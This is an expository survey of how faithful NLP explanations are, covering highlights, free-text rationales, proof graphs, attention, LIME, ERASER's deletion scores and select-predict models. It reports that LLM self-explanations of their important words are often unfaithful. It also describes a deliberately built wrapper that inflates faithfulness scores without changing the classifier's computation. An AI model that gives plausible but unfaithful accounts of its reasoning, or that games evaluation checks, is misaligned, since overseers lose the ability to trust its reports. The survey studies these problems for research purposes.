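# Highlights, free-text explanations and proof graphs: what three forms of explanation show about how language models reason

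## The three forms of explanation and the meaning of faithfulness

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. People use these models to sort documents, check claims, answer questions and write code. The model computes each answer using millions or billions of learned parameters, and nothing in that arithmetic is recognizable as a reason. Explainable natural language processing is the field that tries to supply readable reasons. Developers want them to find errors and hidden biases, and users want them to decide whether to rely on an answer.

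An explanation of a model's answer can be a set of highlighted words in the input, a passage of ordinary text, or a graph of facts joined by inference steps. It is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. An explanation in any of these forms can look like the model's reasoning even if it only gives what a reader finds a good reason for the answer.

### What a local explanation explains

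*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, separates local from global explanations. A global explanation describes how a model works across all its data, for instance that a classifier relies heavily on negation words. A local explanation describes why the model gave a particular answer for one input. Highlights, free-text explanations and proof graphs are normally local.

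*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations, limiting its scope to explanations that justify a decision about an input and excluding explanations of the world. For example, one question in PIQA, a commonsense dataset, asks how to separate an egg yolk. The correct answer, which describes squeezing a water bottle against the yolk and letting suction lift it, explains how to do something. A local explanation would also have to justify choosing this answer, for instance by stating that separating an egg means pulling the yolk out and that suction provides the force.

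### One example in three forms

Wiegreffe and Marasović sort explanations into highlights, free-text explanations and structured explanations. One of their examples comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). In the example, a race dog is on a track in the premise and in a yard in the hypothesis, and the label is contradiction.

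A highlight is a set of words, phrases or whole sentences taken from the input. For the race dog, the obvious choice is "track" in the premise and "yard" in the hypothesis. This example comes from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset whose annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradicting pair. A computer can store a highlight as word positions alone. In the copy of e-SNLI on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, one neutral pair has the hypothesis "They are doing yardwork". Its highlight is a single span from position 3 to position 4, which picks out "yardwork". The list for the premise is empty because annotators could mark only the hypothesis in neutral pairs.

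Researchers usually want a highlight to be compact and sufficient (the marked words alone indicate the label), and some also want it to be comprehensive (the unmarked words don't indicate it). Tan (2022) argues in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that marked words show the evidence but not how it leads to the label, which is true even of highlights that meet all three criteria. A reader who sees "track" and "yard" fills in the connection without noticing. Highlights also can't explain labels that depend on something being absent, such as "no personal attack", because there are no words to mark.

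The free-text explanation for the same item is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard". Neither input sentence contains this fact. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that extracted words are necessarily insufficient for tasks that depend on commonsense knowledge, and that free text has to supply what is missing. But free text is also less precise. In this example, "usually" allows exceptions, and the sentence leaves open whether being usually absent is enough for a contradiction.

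Structured explanations put constraints on what the explainer may write, such as a fixed set of inference rules, and they have no single definition. A dataset called QED explains the answer to a question about who sang a James Bond theme song in set steps: choose a sentence from the text, match a phrase in the question with a phrase that refers to the same thing, then confirm that the sentence entails the answer. A proof graph is the kind of structured explanation in which statements are joined by inference steps. The e-SNLI dataset contains no proof graphs, so the following one for the race dog is a constructed illustration:

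1. The race dog is on the track. (premise)
2. No part of the track lies in anyone's yard.
3. Both sentences describe the same dog at the same moment. (assumption of the task)
4. At that moment the dog is not in a yard. (from 1 and 2)
5. The hypothesis, which puts the dog in a yard, is false. (from 3 and 4)

Writing the graph reveals an assumption, statement 3, that is missing from the free-text sentence. It also requires deciding whether to keep the word "usually". If statement 2 included it, statement 4 could conclude only that the dog is probably not in a yard. The graph leaves it out so that the conclusion follows necessarily, but this makes statement 2 a stronger claim, which might be false for an owner with a very large garden.

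### Faithful, plausible, correct, valid

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other.

The sentence pairs in e-SNLI show this clearly because they contain accidental clues. When a hypothesis contains a word like "nobody" or "sleeping", the pair is usually a contradiction. As Camburu and colleagues recount, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that received only the hypotheses, and it chose the right label 67% of the time. If this classifier labelled the race-dog pair a contradiction and somebody attached the sentence about race tracks and yards, the label would be right and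 the explanation would be convincing. But the explanation would certainly be unfaithful, because the classifier never received the word "track".

An explanation can also be faithful without being convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues described a document classifier that separated texts on Christianity from texts on atheism with 94% accuracy, but relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A highlight that marks those words is faithful, but no reader would accept it as a reason for the label. Lyu and colleagues give the extreme example of a complete copy of the model's weights, which would be perfectly faithful and would convince nobody. They also point out that when an explanation looks odd, the model may really work that way, or the explanation may be wrong about the model.

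Correctness is a property of the answer. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer describes the faulty process that produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against testing faithfulness with gold labels, the answers that a dataset counts as right. Validity is a property of an argument. A proof is valid if every step follows from its premises. The race-dog graph is valid, but it would be an unfaithful explanation of the hypothesis-only classifier, which used none of it. If a model reaches its answer through a fallacy, a faithful explanation includes the fallacy and is therefore invalid.

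Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge assumes is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because an obviously bad one would at least make the judge suspicious.

### Why there is no answer key

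Anyone with a model's weights can record every number in its computation, but there is no agreed way to translate those numbers into reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of explanations known to be faithful and train a system on them.

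Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and the tests rest on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg set out:

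- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Lyu and colleagues reject this with a simple counterexample: different sorting algorithms return the same list by entirely different procedures.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes completely between two near-identical inputs with the same answer would then be suspect.
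- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Tests that delete highlighted words depend on this, and Jacovi and Goldberg take care not to endorse it.

Tests of faithfulness still do not agree with one another. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) trained models to do better on one measure of the faithfulness of written reasoning and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. She concludes that the measures capture different facets of faithfulness and that researchers should not treat them as interchangeable. Some groups have built tasks in which researchers can tell from the output which intermediate computations must have taken place. Researchers can then check explanations against those known computations, but, as Sun notes, only for that particular task.

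Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and on which kinds of input, instead of whether it is faithful at all. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and on some inputs the lost information will matter. Anyone who searches long enough can therefore find a counterexample to any method. If one counterexample were enough to call a method unfaithful, every method would fail, and the label would not help anyone choose between them.

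This seems right, though they supplied no scale and left the field to develop one. Anyone who reports a degree of faithfulness also has to state where it holds. A method that is accurate on 95 of 100 inputs may fail on the five where the model relies on a person's race or gender.

### Which comes first, the answer or the explanation

Whether an explanation could have influenced the answer depends on how the system produced the two. Lyu and colleagues distinguish three designs, which Sun writes as probabilities. Here x is the input, y is the answer, z is the explanation, and p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

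In a predict-then-explain system, the model draws an answer y from p(y | x), and an explainer then draws a post hoc explanation z from p(z | x, y). Since y does not depend on z, nothing guarantees that z describes how the model produced y, though it may.

An explain-then-predict system draws an explanation z from p(z | x) and then answers. In Lyu and colleagues' account, the predictor receives only the explanation, so the answer comes from p(y | z). Sun's formula, p(y | x, z), also gives the predictor the input, so the predictor can ignore the explanation. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and can read while answering, fits Sun's formula. Only the design Lyu and colleagues describe could be called "faithful by construction", and even that design guarantees only that the answer depends on z, not how it does. For example, a predictor could respond to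 the number of words in a highlight rather than their meaning.

A joint system draws the answer y and the explanation z together from p(y, z | x). Wiegreffe and colleagues study joint systems in which a single model outputs an answer and a free-text explanation, and they call such models self-rationalizing. They warn that a large model trained both to answer and to imitate human explanations might learn to do each well without sharing any information between the two tasks.

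All three forms of explanation fit all three designs:

| | Answer first | Explanation first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | A program deletes words from the input of a finished classifier and marks those whose loss changes the output most | One model selects words and another predicts from those words alone | One model outputs a label and copies out words of the input |
| Free text | A text generator receives the input and the predicted label and writes a justification | One model writes an explanation and another predicts from that text alone | One model writes the label and the explanation as a single output |
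| Proof graph | A system receives a finished answer and searches for facts and steps that lead to it | A system derives one statement at a time and takes its answer from the result | One model writes the answer and the whole proof in one pass |

A finished explanation doesn't necessarily show which column it came from. Camburu and colleagues built two free-text systems on the same data, both of which output a label and an explanation. One predicts the label, puts it as a word at the start of the explanation, and generates the rest from there. The other writes the explanation from the sentence pair, and a separate network then assigns the label from the explanation alone.

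Proofs allow the same comparison. Both versions of ProofWriter, a system that Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark published in 2021, decide whether a hypothesis follows from given premises and output a proof. Lyu and colleagues count the version that derives the proof step by step as faithful by construction, but not the version that generates the entire proof at once, because nothing makes that version's answer depend on its proof.

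### What human explanations can stand in for

Datasets such as e-SNLI contain hundreds of thousands of human explanations that can be compared with a model's. A close match is evidence that the model's explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful, because the annotators were justifying the label that the dataset counts as correct, without seeing a model. Often they had not chosen the label themselves. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues showed them the premise, the hypothesis and the label together.

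Tan draws on psychology to argue that human explanations are not a reliable record even of human reasoning. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) suggest that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. People also skip steps they take for granted in everyday explanations.

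Annotators' explanations also depend on the instructions. For one film-review dataset, annotators were asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and for another, all words that reflect the sentiment. These instructions probably led to different highlights. Annotators can also be careless. In one version of CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions, the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" appears for 529 different items, and Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that a single annotator wrote them all. They also warn against assuming that a label has only one correct explanation, so a mismatch between a model's explanation and the human one proves little either.

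Models trained on human explanations have the same problem. Lyu and colleagues observe that in systems that explain after predicting, this supervision optimizes the explainer for plausibility, not faithfulness. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), presents e-SNLI and the models trained on it, and lists as an open question how to verify that the generated explanations faithfully describe the model's decision-making.

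## Highlights taken from a finished model, and tests that delete words

A trained classifier outputs a label and a probability. To get a highlight from the classifier, researchers compute an importance score for each token (a word or piece of a word) and mark the tokens with the highest scores. They usually mark a fixed percentage of the tokens, as Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues note in *UNIREX* (2022). Because the researchers choose that percentage, the length of the highlight does not show how many words the model needed.

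### How the methods score words

Attention weights are the easiest scores to get, because the model computes them anyway. An attention layer builds a new representation h by taking a weighted average of the representations of the tokens, v₁ to vₙ:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER* that earlier layers have already mixed information between the tokens. A large weight on "film" in "a dreadful film" might therefore be due to "dreadful". So although the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and add up to 1, a weight of 0.4 on a token doesn't necessarily mean that the token is 40% of the reason.

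A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and gradient methods measure the gradient, which is the rate at which the probability of the predicted label changes when those numbers change slightly. These methods can miss a decisive word when the model is almost certain of its prediction, because a small change to any word then barely changes the probability, and every gradient is close to zero.

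Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by starting from an uninformative baseline b and moving to the real input x in small steps. Each number xᵢ in the input gets the score

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂p(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

where p is the probability of the predicted label and t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real text). Adding up the scores of a token's numbers gives the token's score, and all the scores together add up to p(x) − p(b). The result depends on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested all zeros for text, while Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, used a row of mask tokens, which are special symbols that stand for a missing word.

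LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no access to the inside of the model:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a different random set of words removed.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the probability of the original label.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which words are present.
4. Use each word's weight in the linear model as its score.

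A simpler method deletes one word at a time and records the drop in probability. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for the model to reach its answer. Deleting one of them barely changes the probability, so both words score close to zero even though the answer depends on them. LIME removes both words in some of its copies of the review, so it can detect their joint effect, but it may need to run the model thousands of times for one highlight.

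In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) search for the whole highlight at once. They adjust a mask over the text until the visible words give a high probability, the hidden words give a low one, and the visible words form continuous passages. They want continuous passages because "good" has a different effect after "not", and a reader needs to see the neighbouring words to know whether a "not" is there.

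Each of these methods defines importance differently, and they often mark different words in the same text.

### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) describes the two main experiments in Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). The first compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and the correlation was often weak. In the second, Jain and Wallace searched for different attention weights that would leave a trained model's prediction almost unchanged. They often found some, and concluded that the original weights could not be the explanation of the prediction.

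Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this experiment separated the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. In a real model, training shapes the attention weights along with everything else, and nobody had shown that training could produce the substitute weights. They also rejected the assumption that an explanation has to be the only one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a later mathematical study, sums up their position as "an explanation, not the explanation".

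Jain and Wallace thought that a second set of weights giving the same answer refuted the first, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a prediction could have several explanations. The experiment shows that the output depended less on the exact weights than someone looking at a coloured heat map would suppose. But Jain and Wallace used simple recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, so this may not hold for other models. The weak correlation with gradients is even less conclusive, because when two measures disagree, either could be wrong.

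Later work mostly compared attention with the alternatives. Serrano and Smith deleted words in order of importance and counted how many deletions it took to change the model's decision. They found that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). Bastings and Filippova, whom *Order in the Court* (2021) cites, asked why researchers focused on attention when methods designed to measure importance already existed.

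### Two scores from deleted words

ERASER, the benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues built, made deletion tests standard. It combines seven datasets with human highlights and defines two scores for a model's own highlights. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text x, m(r) for the probability of the same label on the highlight r alone, and m(x∖r) for its probability on the text without the highlight. Then:

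comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing it should reduce the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because the highlight alone should preserve that confidence. Suppose a model is 0.90 confident on the full text, 0.85 on the highlight alone and 0.30 on the text without it. The highlight's sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, but all figures here follow ERASER's convention.

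For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues repeated the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. They compared three such methods against random scores. FEVER, one of the datasets below, contains claims to check against a text.

| | Film reviews: comp. | Film reviews: suff. | FEVER: comp. | FEVER: suff. | e-SNLI: comp. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
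| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME scores best in every column. Attention is hardly better than random on FEVER, and its sufficiency on e-SNLI is worse than random. Yet on film reviews, attention agreed with the human highlights better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). If the two scores really measure faithfulness, this is another example of the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. But LIME has a built-in advantage on these scores, because it chooses words by deleting words and measuring how the probability changes, and the test evaluates them the same way.

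### Human highlights under the same test

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied the two scores to highlights made by people, and many of these highlights scored poorly. On five of six datasets, the human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, than for simple classifiers such as logistic regression.

Some of these failures come from the annotators. In one Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one, so the model still had enough evidence after the marked attack was removed. Other failures come from the model. The polite comment "makes sense. have a good one" has an empty highlight, which scores as almost perfectly sufficient because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text.

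Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the score for an empty text. Suppose the model in the worked example were 0.80 confident with no words. An empty highlight would then have a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and the real highlight, with a sufficiency of 0.05, would close only half of that gap. If the model's confidence on an empty text were 0.10, the gap would be 0.80 and the same highlight would close 94% of it, but its ERASER score would still be 0.05.

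Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked whether good sufficiency identifies human highlights that a model can learn from. They fine-tuned four small language models on 14 versions of six tasks. In one experiment they used attention regularisation, which penalises a model during training when its attention weights depart from the human highlight. This raised the average score on 6 to 8 of the 14 versions, depending on the model. The clearest benefit was for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. Its score for recognising arguments rose by 14% on topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

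Sufficiency did not predict where the highlights would help. The researchers expected models to do best on texts with sufficient highlights, but most of the models they examined were more often right on the texts with the worst sufficiency. They conclude that the score measures the effect of the surrounding words and propose renaming it "contextual impact". Part of this pattern may come from how the score is calculated. Their illustration uses the probability of the correct label, which is high on the full text when the model is right and so has more room to fall when the surrounding words are deleted.

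### Text unlike the training data

Both scores depend on the model's output for texts that nobody would write. In the race-dog example, keeping only the highlight leaves "track" and "yard". Training a classifier on whole sentences doesn't determine how it should label two isolated nouns.

A common objection is that when deleting words lowers a model's confidence, researchers can't tell whether the cause was the missing information or the strangeness of the remaining text. Hase and colleagues think this is not quite right, because for a particular trained model the cause is clear: removing the words changed the output. They object instead that the size of the change depends on things unrelated to what the model learned, such as the random numbers it started from.

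In one hypothetical example, a BERT model is trained to label single words from a dictionary as positive or negative. A word's importance is the drop in the predicted label's probability when a mask token replaces the word. The model never saw a mask token during this training, so its output for one is largely accidental. If the model gives "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative and gives the mask token 0.05, the importance of "awful" is 0.90. Another training run with the same data might produce a model that gives the mask token 0.90, which would make the importance 0.05, although both models learned the same thing about "awful".

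The results also depend on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and measured how much accuracy each model lost. With BERT on film-review sentences, replacing the words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with mask tokens. The extra loss came from the replacement, since the missing words were the same.

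Their remedy is to make such texts familiar by adding a second copy of every training example, with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also made many of the explanation scores worse. For example, searching through random highlights and keeping the best one gave a sufficiency of about −0.02 on the SNLI sentence pairs with an ordinary model, and 0.15 with a model trained on masked texts. It's easier to find an odd set of words that pushes an ordinary model's confidence to 0 or 1, so a good score comes partly from finding the model's quirks.

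Despite LIME's good results, this random search beat it on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons in the same experiments, when both used the same number of model runs.

### A wrapper that raises the scores

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues built a wrapper that raises a classifier's ERASER scores without improving its highlights. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

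The wrapper contains a second model, the case detector, which receives every text first. The authors trained it to recognise whether a text is an original, the highlighted words alone, or the text with its highlight removed, and in the last two cases also which label the classifier had predicted. This is easy to learn because text with missing words looks different from ordinary text. The wrapper then acts as follows:

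- For an original text, it runs the classifier as usual.
- For a highlight alone, it outputs a probability of 1 for the label.
- For a text without its highlight, it outputs a probability of 0 for the label.

In the worked example, the full text still gets 0.90, but the highlight alone now gets 1 and the remainder gets 0. Comprehensiveness therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and sufficiency improves from 0.05 to −0.10, the best possible values for a model that is 0.90 confident on the full text.

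The results on film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the highlight, were:

| | Comp. before | Comp. with wrapper | Suff. before | Suff. with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Classification performance on ordinary reviews stayed the same. The predictions and highlights typically did too, though a few may have changed because the case detector was right only 85% to 94% of the time. Comprehensiveness had much more room to improve than sufficiency. With the highlight removed, the original classifier's confidence still averaged 77.7%, probably because a long review contains plenty of other evidence. The wrapper cut this to 1.6%.

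Random highlights with the wrapper scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.18 to 0.38 for the real methods without it. The random figures for BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, are exactly the same, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The attention result doesn't depend on the random figures. Attention gained 0.71 in comprehensiveness while the computation on ordinary reviews stayed essentially the same, so the score can't measure how well the highlight describes that computation.

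This wrapper has to be built deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models have inflated scores. But the scores can become misleading when people train models to improve them. Chan and colleagues, for instance, train the classifier itself to improve its comprehensiveness and sufficiency, along with its accuracy and the similarity of its highlights to human ones. Such a classifier could come to rely more on the highlighted words, or it could just learn to respond differently to texts with missing words, as the wrapper does. We couldn't tell which had happened from the two scores alone.

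### Replies: masked training and planted shortcuts

Training on masked texts, as Hase and colleagues proposed two years before the wrapper, deals with accidental distortions, because the model's output for a few leftover words then reflects something it learned from data. This training doesn't prevent deliberate gaming, since somebody could still put a case detector in front of the trained model. Hsia and colleagues add that retraining produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. This matters if the original is already in use, but much less if the developer plans for masked training from the start and deploys the result.

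They also attacked EVAL-X, a test for systems in which one part selects words and another predicts from them. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked texts, to check whether the selected words support the label. Using nothing about the classifier except the label it had predicted, they selected the ten words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator recovered the correct label from these words 83.7% of the time, against 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews, which was close enough to pass. Even with an evaluator trained on masked texts, the test did not show whether the classifier had relied on the selected words.

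Researchers can test highlights without deleting words by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know which words the model relies on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings et al., 2022) inserted artificial words into training texts so that the words determined the label, confirmed that the trained model relied on them, and then checked whether each attribution method ranked them at the top. Some popular versions of the methods did badly even on simple shortcuts. However, a planted word is an unusually clear reason, and a method that finds it may still fail when a model combines weak evidence from thirty words.

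Real shortcuts are harder to verify, but *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) makes progress. It uses a language model to propose suspicious patterns in a dataset, such as the word "never" in pairs labelled as contradictions. It then rewrites examples in ordinary language to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and measures whether the classifier's probability for the label falls. Of ten patterns found in a large inference dataset, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The paper does not test highlights, but patterns confirmed this way could serve as natural test cases for them. The results would also show which models to test them on, since a highlight of "never" could be faithful for one classifier and wrong for another trained on the same data.

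### Highlights on request

Researchers can ask a large language model which words were important. This is convenient, but the reply is still a post hoc explanation and is not guaranteed to be faithful.

*Are self-explanations from large language models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tested such self-explanations for consistency. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) describes the procedure. The model classifies a text and lists its important words. A program replaces those words with "[REDACTED]", which keeps the sentence structure intact, and the model classifies the result in a new session. If the listed words mattered, the answer should change. Madsen and colleagues found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the dataset.

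In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) suspect that poor classification caused much of this variation. Some of their models gave the same answer to almost every sentence pair in e-SNLI. For two of them, hiding the entire input changed fewer than 2% of answers, so no highlight could have passed the test. After fine-tuning the models on the task until they classified well, the researchers repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI answers that changed after masking.

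| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model on request | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Chosen by the best gradient method | 50.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Chosen at random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Marked by human annotators | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

For two of the three models, the words the model named did worse than random words. This is partly because the models sometimes failed to follow instructions and named too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left less to mask. Still, the best gradient method beat the requested highlights for every model on all three datasets.

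The last two rows show that masking random words changed more than a quarter of the answers, so only changes beyond that level count in favour of a highlight. Human highlights did at least as well as the best gradient method, though the annotators never saw the models. Masking the words a person needs to solve a task often makes it unsolvable, and a model's answer may change for that reason. A changed answer shows that the original answer depended on something in the masked words, but not whether the highlight reveals anything specific to that model.

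Doi and colleagues tried to train models to give better replies. For each text, they replaced one word at a time with "[REDACTED]" and found the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. They then trained the model to name that word. On short posts labelled as positive or negative, the share of replies that passed the test rose from 0.120 to 0.300 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 0.140 to 0.255 for one with 13 billion. These gains are larger than they look, because removing even the most influential word changed the answer in only about a third of a sample of these texts, since most posts contain more than one clue. On news topics, however, the smaller model's share fell from 0.248 to 0.199.

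The training carried over to other tasks to some extent. After learning to name important words in the posts, the larger model improved by 0.072 on sentence pairs and 0.044 on news. It also got better at a different kind of explanation, rewriting a text so that its own answer would change. The model named different kinds of words for different tasks ("hate" and "love" for posts, "Iraq" and "Google" for news). The paper presents these results as signs of a more general ability.

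The training examples came from the same replacement procedure as the test, so the model may instead have learned which words tend to change classifiers' outputs in general. It could then pass without any information about its own computation. Training a model on the words that influence a different model would help test this. If its replies improved as much as they did after training on its own influential words, the training would have taught it about texts and not about itself. Doi and colleagues did not run this comparison. The models in both studies also date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters in these tests, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

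### What an accurate highlight leaves out

Tan's point is that marked words show the evidence but not how it leads to the label. This is true even when a highlight marks exactly the words the model used. For example, the model may have counted "not" as a negative word and "good" as a positive word, or it may have read them as a phrase. Some methods score pairs of words to recover part of this information. In a fact-checking example from Sun, the name "Rodney" occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Scoring single words can mark the name as important, but only a score for the pair can show that the match mattered. A pair score still doesn't show whether the model treated the two words as the same person, as opposites, or as cause and effect.

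Highlights also leave out knowledge from outside the input, so two models can share a highlight for different reasons. In the race-dog example, one model might mark "track" and "yard" because it has learned the fact about race tracks and yards, and another because it has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever two sentences name different places. Both models would give the same answer and the same accurate highlight on the original pair, but the second would wrongly answer "contradiction" if one sentence put the dog "in the garden" and the other put it "on the lawn".

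## Models that predict from the highlighted words alone

Researchers use deletion tests to try to work out, after a classifier has answered, which words it relied on. A select-predict model avoids this by making the highlight part of the computation. One part selects words, and a second part has to answer from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016).

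### Two networks and a mask

Lei and colleagues worked with beer reviews whose writers had also rated the beer's appearance, smell and other qualities. For one of these ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the model works as follows:

1. The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of being selected.
2. It draws a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) for each word. This list of ones and zeros is the mask, z.
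3. The mask blanks out every word with a 0, and the remaining words are the highlight.
4. The predictor receives the highlight and outputs a rating.

The training data contain no human highlights, only reviews and ratings. Both networks learn together by minimising one cost:

cost(z, x, y) = (predicted rating − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the review, y is the true rating, and zₜ is the mask's value for word number t. The first term penalises wrong predictions, so the selector has to pass on useful words. The second counts the selected words, because otherwise the selector could pass on the entire review. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

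For example, the masks 0 1 1 1 0 0 and 0 1 0 1 0 1 both select three words, but the first has two switches and the second has five. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, which gives the first mask a penalty of 3λ₁ + 4λ₁ = 7λ₁ and the second 3λ₁ + 10λ₁ = 13λ₁.

For ratings of appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance. The figure was 80.6% for highlights of about the same length chosen by attention weights. This is evidence of plausibility, but the test is fairly easy. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, point out that reviewers often describe each quality of the beer in a single sentence, so a selector can find the right sentence from its topic.

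### Why the mask is hard to train

The average review has about 145 words, which allows 2¹⁴⁵ different masks (more than 10⁴³), too many to compute the loss for each one. Ordinary gradient training doesn't work either, because each mask value must be either 0 or 1. A tiny change to the selector usually leaves the mask unchanged, so it doesn't show which direction would reduce the loss.

Lei and colleagues therefore drew a few masks at random for each review and estimated the gradient from them:

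gradient ≈ average of cost(z, x, y) × ∂ log p(z | x)/∂θ

where θ stands for the selector's parameters and p(z | x) is the probability it gives to the mask. Each training step then makes expensive masks less likely relative to cheap ones. This technique, called REINFORCE, is noisy. The whole mask gets a single cost, so if it selects twenty words, the cost doesn't show which of them helped.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the hard choice with a random number that can still land exactly on 0 or 1. They draw a number k between 0 and 1 from a distribution that the selector controls, stretch it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and cut off whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

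t = −0.1 + 1.2k, mask value = min(1, max(0, t))

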